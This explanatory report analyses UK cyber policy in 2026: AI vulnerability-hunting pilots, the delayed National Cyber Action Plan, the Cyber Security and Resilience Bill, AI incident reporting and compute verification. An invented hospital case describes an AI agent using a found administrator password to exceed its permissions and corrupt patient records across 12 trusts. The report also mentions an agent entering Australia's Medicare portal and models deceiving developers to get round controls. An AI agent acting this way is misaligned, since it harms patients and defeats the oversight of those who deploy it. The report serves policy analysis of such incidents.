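Narayan's figure of 1,352 vulnerabilities averages about 2.5 for each of the 548 repositories and 75 for each of the 18 departments. He did not say whether it includes the 407 findings from June, but it probably does, because the Cabinet Office linked to the June case study when it announced the total.

| | First hackathons (June) | Both pilots (October) |
|---|---|---|
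| Vulnerabilities | 407 | 1,352 |
| Organisations | 9 | 18 |
| Repositories | Not published | 548 |
| Type of code | Public only | Not stated |
| Cost of using the models | £13,000 | Not published |

It is hard to judge the danger from the averages because the government has not published a breakdown by severity or department. The total could include ten critical flaws or several hundred. Readers also cannot tell whether the DWP, which suffered the November attack, took part.

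"Addressed" is also vague. In June, departments already knew about some of the 407 flaws and had other protections in place against them. They patched the critical and high-risk flaws that they judged an attacker could exploit. When DCMS confirmed the overall results on 1 December, it again gave an assurance only that departments had fixed the critical flaws. Some of the 1,352 flaws may therefore still be waiting for a fix, or a department may have decided to accept the risk. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, wrote that the government had patched "hundreds", which is more than the centre claimed.

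There is no count of false alarms, and the Cabinet Office calls the vulnerabilities "potential", so people may not have confirmed all 1,352. When AISI asked a coding agent to review its source code, it got many poor reports. An experienced engineer found that many of the supposed flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice, and some were deliberate design choices. If three in four of the government's candidates had been false, staff would have had to check about 5,400 to confirm 1,352.

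Narayan also did not say how much code the pilots left out. The Government Digital Service alone has published more than 1,000 repositories, though many are no longer in use. Departments also depend on private code and on software that suppliers own.

It is unclear how many of these flaws cheaper tools would have found. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan told the BBC in October that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. If he meant these pilots, about 37 per cent of the 1,352 flaws were previously unknown. But a flaw can be unknown simply because nobody had run an ordinary scanner on that code.

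Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). This claim about speed is quite believable, but the unit has not published a comparison showing that AI also finds more flaws. To do that, it would need to give the same repositories to scanners and human reviewers and count the flaws that only the models caught.

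### The extension of 12 October

Narayan announced an "urgent extension" of the programme and said he would lead it with the security minister and the cyber minister at DCMS. Muncaster quoted him as saying that they want to find weaknesses before attackers do, protect essential government systems and respond better to new threats. The programme will keep working on the "highest risk systems". The Cabinet Office expects it to reduce risk in the short term and later to support wider use of AI across the public sector.

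Ministers have not named the systems that come first, which is sensible because a public list would help attackers. They also have not said how many departments the programme will cover or set a deadline or target for repairs, and the reason for this is less clear. The Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers the government's own cyber security, has a "scaling" phase from 2027 to 2029, but an urgent programme presumably needs to move faster.

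Chapman reported in December that the extension has £24 million. The June hackathons spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. At that price, £24 million would buy more than 1,800 times as many tokens, so the programme can afford to spend most of its money on the people who check and repair flaws. The government has not said how it will divide the money.

The October Budget package also included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". These are separate schemes. Stan noted that the Treasury did not say when their tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight.

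### Why repair can become the bottleneck

A model can search a repository much faster than people can deal with the results. Somebody who knows the code has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that the service still works and release the new version. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing" and warned that weak filtering moves the work onto security teams that are already stretched.

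AISI found that pointing a coding agent at source code took little effort to start but the most staff time, because only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important reports. Letting an agent probe a working system took longer to set up but gave clearer results. One model, using under £150 of tokens, found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

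A department that has the average 75 flaws and can repair five a week will finish in 15 weeks if no new ones are found. But if the model finds eight more each week, the backlog will grow by three a week and reach 231 after a year. Further searching is then useful mainly if it finds flaws worse than those already in the queue.

Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, which shows how large the gap between reporting and repair can become. The maintainers are outsiders, often volunteers, who may need to check each report before acting on it. A government department owns its code and can order its staff to repair it, so the gap is probably smaller for that code. The ledger is a better guide to the open-source components in government services, which departments usually have to wait for someone else to repair.

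Narayan said that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. According to The Record, those figures apply only to critical weaknesses related to internet domains. The median time to fix other flaws fell from 53 days to 32. The backlog of unresolved critical flaws also shrank by about three-quarters, which is an achievement, but a median of 32 days still gives attackers about a month to exploit a typical flaw.

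AI may eventually write many of the repairs as well. The centre saw promise in this, although people would still have to review the changes. Until a repair is ready, other protections can limit the damage, for example by restricting what an intruder can reach. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for people who defend networks, calls effective security controls the best line of defence as new flaws keep emerging.

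### Sensitive code and foreign suppliers

The June hackathons avoided the main secrecy problem by using public code. The centre then planned to move on to closed-source systems, whose code might reveal how a department detects fraud or where it stores personal data. The model's findings could be even more sensitive than the code, because a ranked list of unrepaired flaws would show an attacker which ones to exploit. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier holds both the code and the findings, at least for a time. Irving has warned that AI companies cannot keep a hostile country from stealing their models, which suggests that they could not protect their customers' secrets from one either.

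An agent that can act on a system needs tighter limits than a model that only reads code. AISI tested a separate copy of its platform that contained no real data, and in one method a researcher approved every action before the model took it. After the July incident, departments should take at least these precautions.

Relying on foreign companies creates a different risk, that of losing access to their models. On 12 June, the day the centre published its results, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models. Muncaster wrote that the effect on the hackathons was unclear. Less than a month after the ban, the US cyber security agency CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos to search federal code for flaws, according to Tarre's *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (2026).

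Losing one supplier matters less if other models do the job nearly as well. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre thought they did, provided a team designed the task properly. Every model AISI tried on its own platform found something worth patching. A department could then run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would also keep its code private. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only 4 to 7 months on AISI's cyber tests in the summer.

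Results from the Firefox browser, however, suggest that the best model can still matter. A commentary on Britain's dependence on foreign tools from RUSI, a defence think tank, notes that Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Earlier testing with Claude Opus had found 22. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the severity of the 271 is undisclosed and the two efforts may have differed in size.

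A reasonable compromise would be to use the strongest foreign models on public code and a government-controlled model on the most sensitive code. The government is also backing domestic suppliers. On 2 December, Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies, announced in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). For now, though, the strongest models are American, so departments need to build their tools so that they can switch models at short notice.

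## The National Cyber Action Plan

Project Dromos searches the government's own code, but private companies run many of the systems that people in Britain depend on. The government's strategy for protecting those systems is the National Cyber Action Plan. Narayan did not publish the plan with the announcements of 12 October. He told Parliament that it was "upcoming", that the Security Minister would present it, and that it would include a "national call to action" for all organisations and businesses.

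The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, had not published the plan by 6 December. On 3 December, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) had promised a launch "next week". Until the plan is published, its only known contents are those ministers have announced or officials have described to journalists, and these could still change.

### Five publication dates

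The plan began as an update to the National Cyber Strategy of 2022. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, promised it by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis*. By April 2026 the government had renamed it an action plan. The later dates come mostly from unnamed officials and other sources cited in Martin's (2026) *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*.

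| Source of the date | Expected publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden, 2025 | By the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Jarvis, April 2026 | "This summer" | Missed |
| Unnamed sources, July 2026 | 6 July | Postponed after Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister |
| Unnamed sources, early November 2026 | Mid-November | Missed, for unclear reasons |
| Unnamed sources, late November 2026 | 9 December | Still to come on 6 December |

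Martin reported the latest delay on 26 November, the day of the cyber-attack on McFadden's current department, the DWP.

The delay may have helped in one way, because a strategy published at the end of 2025 would have come out months before Claude Mythos Preview and would probably have needed rewriting. But it has also left companies without an overall plan in the year the threat changed most. Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Martin that the plan's continued absence was "not just frustrating, it is serious".

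An action plan should set out how and when the government will act, and Martin's sources expected the critical details to be in the implementation schedule. When the plan appears, that schedule will be a better guide to its worth than the list of aims.

### Plans and bills with similar names

The Government Cyber Action Plan, which ministers published in January 2026, covers the public sector's own systems. It came with more than £210 million and a new Government Cyber Unit to coordinate how departments handle risks and incidents, according to the press release *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*. In a written statement to Parliament, the government said that the unit would hold departments to account for their security, so that the government "truly defends as one".

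The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place legal duties on essential services but would not cover most of the public sector. An expert quoted in RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026) thought ministers had timed the January plan partly to soften criticism of this gap. The EU's equivalent law does cover the public sector.

| Measure | Main target | Force | Position on 6 December 2026 |
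|---|---|---|---|
| Government Cyber Action Plan | Departments and public services | Government policy | Published in January |
| National Cyber Action Plan | The wider economy | Voluntary measures and proposals for new law | Unpublished |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services | Law | Enforcement not expected until 2028 |
| National Security Bill | Includes ransomware and computer misuse | Law | Expected in Parliament in 2027 |

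The National Cyber Action Plan and the National Security Bill partly overlap. For example, the plan will include a ban on ransom payments by schools, councils and hospitals, which will need the bill to give it legal force.

### Why the state is involved in company security

In September 2025, a cyber-attack stopped all vehicle production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and found that the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations in the carmaker's supply chain. The Record reported that the company put its own loss at £680 million. If the two figures are roughly comparable, others bore nearly two-thirds of the cost. The government underwrote a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers.

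A board that considers only its own company's losses will therefore tend to spend less on security than would be best for the country. This is the best economic argument for a national plan, and it is strongest for companies that many others depend on.

The plan will reportedly have three pillars, called Threat, Growth and Resilience. People familiar with it also expect it to reflect a lecture that the NCSC's Richard Horne gave in June. Horne divided the problem into three "spaces". Individual organisations defend themselves in the near space, while the state takes offensive action against attackers in the far space. The "mid space" between them consists of shared cloud, technology and telecommunications infrastructure, most of which is privately owned. Horne wanted the government to work with the companies that run this infrastructure to disrupt attackers and make it harder to attack.

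The plan may help small firms most in the mid space. If a telecoms company blocks a server that criminals use, it protects thousands of customers who may never have heard of the threat. A leaflet on passwords, by contrast, helps only the firms that read it and act on it.

### What boards and small firms can expect

The clearest request to company boards is already public. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge on 7 July, although the plan it was meant to accompany had just slipped. The government describes this voluntary pledge as a central pillar of the plan. Companies that sign it commit to three things:

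- making cyber security a responsibility of the board
- joining the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tips off organisations about threats such as an imminent ransomware attack
- spreading Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, among their suppliers

Reports differ on how demanding the third commitment is. The Record wrote that companies would require the certificate across their supply chains, while SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) described them as promoting it. A small supplier may lose a contract if it lacks a required certificate, but it can ignore encouragement to get one.

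Small and medium-sized businesses will also get £90 million of support, including access to NCSC services. That is about £16 for each of Britain's roughly 5.5 million such businesses, so shared services make more sense than grants. The money may not be new, because SC Media UK's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* mentioned the same amount when the Pledge was new.

The firmest measures announced so far concern ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure will not be allowed to pay. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

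Officials had earlier proposed that every victim should have to report, and that victims outside the ban should have to tell them before paying, so that the government could block illegal payments to people under sanctions. Companies will now disclose payments only after making them. If the government defines a medium-sized business in the usual way, as one with at least 50 employees, more than 99 per cent of British businesses will be exempt, although the rest employ about half of the private-sector workforce.

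The ban is meant to deter criminals from attacking organisations that cannot pay. But the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure companies it covers. An attacker can guess that the ban covers a hospital, but may not know whether it covers a logistics firm. Ransomware gangs also often attack whatever they can get into and find out later who owns it. The ban will do little to deter hostile states that want information or disruption more than money. Horne said that state actors had links to 75 per cent of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers that the NCSC handled between June 2024 and May 2026.

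### The parts that respond to AI

Narayan promised that the plan would set out an approach to cyber security "for the age of AI". Its best-known AI component is Cyber Shield, a programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). The agents would also find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure networks. An AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester will train government specialists.

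The Cabinet Office put the October Budget's total for cyber defence at £154 million. That equals the sum of the £60 million for Cyber Shield, the £70 million for the NCSC's vulnerability centre and the £24 million for the search of government systems. If ministers reached the total this way, nearly all the money is for tools and staff that the state will control, and ordinary companies will benefit only indirectly.

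For most companies, the best response to AI is still to replace unsupported software and install updates promptly. In *Cyber chief*, a November news release, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. These measures remove many of those weaknesses and don't require any AI.

AI may still change how quickly organisations need to fix security flaws. Cyber Essentials gives them 14 days to install fixes for the most serious ones. That was a reasonable target when attackers needed time and skill to work out an attack from a newly published fix, but a capable model could do that work in hours. The plan would be more useful to companies if it specified whether the 14-day deadline still applies.

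### Voluntary action compared with legal duties

Ministers wrote to the chairs and chief executives of hundreds of companies, including all those in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. More than 60 organisations had signed the pledge by its launch, including Marks & Spencer, Microsoft UK and Vodafone, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. Even if all of them were in the FTSE 350, they would make up only about one in six of its companies.

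Marks & Spencer signed the Pledge after a serious attack in 2025, but SC Media noted that three other well-known victims, the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover, had not. Capita, an outsourcing company that had received a large fine over a data breach, also signed. The government cannot enforce the Pledge, so a signature shows an intention and may be little evidence of a company's security.

Smaller firms follow official advice even less. In the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey of 2025, only about 12 per cent of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials and about 3 per cent held the certificate, 11 years after its launch. The share with a board member responsible for cyber security had fallen from 38 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent, while ministers repeatedly urged boards to take more interest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter*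 (2026) reported in September that Cyber Essentials was still growing, but it is growing from a very low base.

Voluntary reporting has a similar record. The Cabinet Office says that more than 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the past year. The 2025 survey estimated that 19,000 businesses had suffered a ransomware crime in 12 months. The estimate is rough and the periods differ, but the comparison suggests that the authorities hear from only a small fraction of victims.

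Britain also has some evidence of how businesses respond to a legal duty. The General Data Protection Regulation, which threatens large fines for failing to protect personal data, took effect in May 2018. In the government's survey the following year, 30 per cent of businesses said they had changed their cyber security because of it. Cyber Essentials has not come close to that figure in more than a decade. However, most of those businesses had written new policies, and far fewer had changed their technical defences. Businesses can respond to a legal duty with paperwork instead of better security unless a regulator has the staff to check.

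Legislation also takes longer to have an effect than a service like Early Warning, which a company could join this week. The duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as reporting incidents within 24 hours, may not be enforceable until 2028, and the NCSC expects AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure by then.

The evidence favours legal duties for companies whose failure would harm many others, and free services with simple advice for the rest, since many of them can't afford compliance staff. Changes to liability are options in between. Ministers will consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", which could lead to software suppliers paying for some of the damage their flaws cause. Peers have also debated making executives personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Either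 change would probably get more attention from boards than another ministerial letter.

### The Lords committee's criticism

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee argued for more legal duties on 16 November. Its report, *Are we ready?*, states that "the Government appears complacent and the UK is underprepared" in the face of potentially catastrophic risks. The finding was about national resilience as a whole, though press coverage emphasised cyber-attacks. The report also covers food, power cuts and medicines, and the peers were shocked to learn that Britain no longer makes any of its own antibiotics.

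The National Resilience Committee thought the bill would provide a useful minimum for cyber security but was too narrow. Its *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) called on ministers to widen regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. The peers also wanted a legal duty on companies and public bodies to test regularly how they would cope with a crisis. They found that businesses "sit on the fringes" of national planning, and asked the government to examine whether small firms can afford cyber insurance.

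Michael Brunton-Spall of the Government Cyber Unit told the committee that the public sector faced "critically high" cyber risks and had "extremely low levels of resilience", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government's plans were not adequate to the threat, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

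The Cabinet Office thanked the committee and promised to review the report carefully. It agreed that the whole of government and society needed to act, and added, "That is exactly what this government is doing." It did not address the charge of complacency or say which recommendations it would accept. Officials have separately argued that the delays hide substantial work.

Narayan had already warned publicly of a breach, so "complacent" poorly describes what ministers say, though it is a fairer description of how slowly they have acted. The government normally has two months to reply in full to a Lords committee, so its formal answer is due in mid-January 2027.

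## Plans for AI incidents, new legal duties and verification

Most of what ministers have revealed of the National Cyber Action Plan is about keeping attackers out. Narayan's plans for agent incidents, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and verification also deal with AI systems that cause harm without an attacker. Only the bill has made visible progress since 12 October.

| Plan | Settled by 6 December 2026 | Still open |
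|---|---|---|
| Response to agent incidents | The NCSC, AISI and DCMS are working on it | Who leads, with what powers and by when |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Core reporting duties; the government tabled a clause on AI incidents on 19 October | Final text, and the regulations that will fill in the AI duties |
| Verification | A promise to "explore" it | Money, timetable and choice of projects |

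### Why agent incidents are hard to contain

The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. A clerk who misreads an instruction may spoil a few dozen records before a colleague notices, but an agent that makes the same mistake keeps working overnight, and its owner may be running many copies of it.

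Agent incidents can spread widely because many organisations use the same few models, and a model has the same weaknesses wherever it runs. For example, 50 organisations might each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this week. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in a billion. If all 50 use the same agent and the fault is in its model, the chance that they all fail together could be as high as 1 per cent.

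Incidents involving AI agents are also harder to investigate. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a law firm's summary of new rules and guidance, says official guidance warns that agents act quickly and can reach external systems, so an organisation may struggle to identify when and how something went wrong. An agent often uses an account that its owner gave it, so the logs show its actions as permitted activity by an authorised user.

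Narayan told Parliament that officials would have to find the cause of such an incident fast, limit the damage and help anyone it had hurt. Early in his statement he said he was going to "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents, but later he said the government was "taking the first steps". The later, more cautious wording is the better guide, because the government does not appear to have published a plan or named a lead body since.

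The choice of the three bodies makes sense because the NCSC already helps organisations through serious cyber-attacks, AISI can examine the model, and DCMS took over cyber security policy in July. But AI policy went to the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation, so responsibility for an incident that involves both cyber security and AI is now split between two departments.

Organisations that use agents can act before the plan is ready. On 20 August the NCSC urged them to limit what agents can access, monitor what agents do and stay able to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

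### An invented case in a hospital supplier's systems

The following case is invented. A medium-sized company manages patient-record software for 12 hospital trusts. At 11 pm an engineer tells an AI agent to merge duplicate records at one trust. The agent lacks permission to change some of the records, but at 11.40 pm it finds an administrator's password in an old settings file and uses it. The password also works at the other 11 trusts, which have duplicates too, so the agent carries on there. Sometimes it merges the records of two different people who share a name and date of birth.

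If the agent changes one record every two seconds at each trust, it will have changed 162,000 by 7.10 am, when a nurse notices that a patient's penicillin allergy no longer appears on the screen. The supplier's alarms will not have gone off, because the changes look like an administrator's normal work. The nurse's IT desk may well assume the missing allergy is a typing error until a second trust calls.

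Under today's rules, the supplier must tell the trusts without undue delay that it has altered patients' data. The trusts normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection. They must also report to their health regulator within 72 hours if the incident has significantly disrupted care. The supplier has no duty to report to a cyber regulator.

The bill would change that by requiring the supplier, as a managed service provider, to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a full report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive both. But the duty to identify and inform affected customers starts only after the full report, so a trust could wait three days for a formal warning about damage done in one night, although a sensible supplier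 would phone much sooner.

Even a prompt warning might not work, because a message at dawn telling hospital staff to disconnect a supplier and change their passwords looks very much like a fraud. Business Quarter cites a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, in which 46 per cent of 1,000 British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

Several organisations could stop the agent. The supplier can end its session and cancel the password. A trust can cut the connection, though its staff would then have to work on paper. The developer, probably in California, can suspend the supplier's account. The NCSC and AISI can advise them but cannot order them to act. The bill would let ministers give directions for national security, as MPs heard (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026).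 But a botched merger of records may not qualify, and other people could probably be reached faster than a minister at 7.30 am.

The biggest gap is that neither the present rules nor the reporting duties described above require anybody to tell the developer or AISI about an incident, so other users of the same agent may not be warned. A water company could give a similar agent a similar job the next night. Investigators would also need the agent's transcripts, which may be on the developer's computers abroad. A good national plan would therefore include a contact at each developer who can be reached at night, and an agreement to preserve transcripts.

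### What the bill requires

The government announced the bill in the King's Speech of 2024 and explained its contents in the *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement Command Paper* (2025), well before the agent incidents of 2026. The bill updates regulations from 2018 that cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. Westminster Brief records that the government defended this narrow range in Parliament by saying "we regulate only where we must".

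The bill adds medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, companies that control large electrical loads remotely, and data centres. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, gives the threshold for data centres as 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own business. Regulators will be able to designate other companies as critical suppliers. The usual example is Synnovis, a pathology company that criminals attacked in June 2024, disrupting more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, mostly at London hospitals.

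Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, objected in IT Pro's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the bill's focus on critical infrastructure leaves out sectors such as retail, despite the attacks on high street brands in 2025.

The change to what companies must report may matter more than the shorter deadline. The 2018 regulations mainly cover incidents that interrupt a service. The bill also covers significant incidents that affect a system's security without immediately disrupting anything, such as an intruder gaining access to a water company's controls and waiting.

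As introduced, the bill lets regulators fine a company up to £17 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. For less serious breaches, the maximum is £10 million or 2 per cent. The maximum is now £17 million, so it would rise to £40 million for a supplier with a turnover of £1 billion.

Pinsent Masons reported that when Burnham moved cyber security to DCMS in July, James Morris, the head of the think tank CSBR, warned that the split could stall the bill. The bill has since reached the stage at which the two houses settle their remaining differences. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' own amendments on 7 December. Once the houses agree, the bill needs only royal assent.

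### The clause on AI incidents

Narayan used to resist special treatment for AI. When MPs proposed it in February for the clause on reporting, he said he shared their concerns but pointed out that the bill did not specify any risk factors for reporting, according to TheyWorkForYou's record of the debate, *Clause 15*. His argument was reasonable, because the regulator needs to know about an incident that shuts a hospital's systems, whatever the cause.

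Autonomous and adaptive systems fail in unintuitive ways that people can easily miss, according to written evidence to the Commons committee published by UK Parliament. A duty that depends on visible effects will not apply to such failures until they have caused damage.

By 12 October Narayan was considering adding the reporting of near misses, ways to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and reviews of serious AI incidents so that others can learn from them. The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them happening again. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an act, and a consultation with industry will follow.

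Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. In her view, it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, so the Lords' debate of 26 October was probably the only real chance to examine it.

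The two accounts are compatible, because a minister can take a broad power and intend to use it narrowly. That is why the lack of scrutiny matters. Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole, so the debate on the clause was the best opportunity to set limits. Peers had already worried about ministers taking broad powers elsewhere in the bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes one from Lord Clement-Jones to stop ministers using regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice.

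The same list refers to inspection and enforcement powers for AISI. Backbenchers mostly use amendments at that stage to make ministers explain themselves, but this one shows that some peers wanted AISI to become more like the factory inspectorate in Narayan's speech.

In September, peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Alex Sobel had proposed something similar in the Commons. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), defined an emergency as a compromise of important computer systems to which an AI system in a data centre had contributed, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously. The Commons made no decision on the amendment.

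A shutdown power would help if the agent were running in Slough, but it would do little about one running in Virginia unless ministers could make British organisations block it. In the hospital case, switching off the model for the whole country might also interrupt other work that patients depend on. A narrower power to order that one dangerous system be isolated would be easier to use, and the bill's national security directions come close to providing it.

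### Near misses

If the engineer in the hospital case had checked the agent at 11.41 pm, seen the stolen password in use and stopped it, no patient's record would have been wrong and no service would have failed. Under the present rules, the supplier could then have changed the password and told nobody, even though the event would have revealed almost as much about the agent as the full disaster did.

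Aviation shows why such reports are useful. The UK Airprox Board studies cases in which aircraft came too close, and does not assign blame, so pilots have less reason to hide them. Collecting reports centrally can also reveal patterns. If each of 500 operators had one near miss with an agent every two years, none of them would be likely to see a pattern, but a central body would receive 250 reports a year and might notice that 40 involved the same model.

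The difficulty is defining a near miss. Agents often do small things that nobody asked for, and a rule that covered all of them would overwhelm the regulator with reports. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident. A workable rule might require a report when an agent uses access nobody gave it or carries on after an instruction to stop. An engineer can check a log for either without having to judge whether the model was "frontier".

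Fear of punishment is the other obstacle. When a company reports a near miss, it admits that its controls nearly failed, and the regulator receiving the report can fine it. Ministers could follow the aviation model and promise not to penalise honest reports, or they could have companies report to a body without enforcement powers. AISI would be a natural choice, and it published a frank account of its own July incident.

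### Whether the law can reach the developers

A law about hospitals and power companies could also be used to regulate AI developers such as OpenAI, most directly by designating them as critical suppliers. Smith argues that this could happen if an energy company or data centre used a developer's model, or even built on an open-weight one.

That is plausible for a developer contracted to supply a model to the National Grid, but more doubtful for the rest. As introduced, the bill allows designation only if a company supplies the operator directly and a failure of its systems could disrupt the service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. A hospital that gets a model through Microsoft's cloud has Microsoft as its direct supplier. The developer of an open-weight model may not know the hospital exists. The October clause may loosen these conditions, depending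 on the regulations.

A developer with a large British data centre would come under the bill for that site. But the duties mainly concern the data centre's security and continuity, and a model can behave badly even when the data centre is working properly.

The bill is least suited to the incidents that prompted Narayan's speech. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an experimental model on a test run, so OpenAI was not supplying it to anyone in Australia. If such an agent got into an NHS system, the NHS body, as the victim, would have to report it. If the agent got into a DWP system, the bill would probably not require a report, because most of central government is outside its scope.

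Indirect pressure on developers may achieve more. A hospital that must report incidents within 24 hours will want contracts that require its suppliers to tell it about problems within that time. The suppliers will then ask the developers for logs, warnings and a way to stop an agent. Large customers can probably get such terms, but a small clinic will have to accept whatever the developer offers.

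Smith's main worry about reaching further is that developers will launch later in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Delayed and withheld releases are a real drawback, but the figures don't show that this clause would cause many more of them. Britain's rate was 7 per cent without any general law on frontier models, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only 4 points higher.

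### How American reporting rules differ

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

The deadline is longer than Britain's 24 hours, and the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified as a loss of control.

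On 9 October, three days before Narayan's speech, President Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The requirement sounds broader than the Californian rule and applies to the companies whose models Britain most needs to know about. But British officials would presumably learn only what the US government chose to share.

The British and American approaches would work well together because each would make the other's information much more useful. In the hospital case, the supplier would tell British regulators that records were wrong, while the developer would know whether its agent had done the same thing to other customers. According to Telecompaper, the government's October amendments would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. Britain could therefore still exchange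 reports with the United States, but not with Japan, which has its own AI safety institute.

### What outsiders might want to verify

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it honestly. AI verification methods let outsiders check claims about how a company built, tested or used an AI system without relying on the company's word.

One such claim concerns how much computing power a training run used. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved, and the running time. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below SB 53's threshold. With 30,000 chips the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just above it. A developer that used 30,000 chips could therefore avoid the law by declaring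 only 20,000, and nobody could tell from the finished model alone.

Outsiders might also want to know whether a developer removed dangerous material from the training data, whether it has really paused a project, or whether the model on sale is the one AISI tested. Verifying a pause would matter most in an international agreement, since neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down just because the other promises to.

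### How a hardware check could work

Computer chips are a good place to check because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones, which are expensive and hard to hide. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 that works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the model changes slightly, and nobody can work backwards from it to the model.
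2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at different stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the declared run.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

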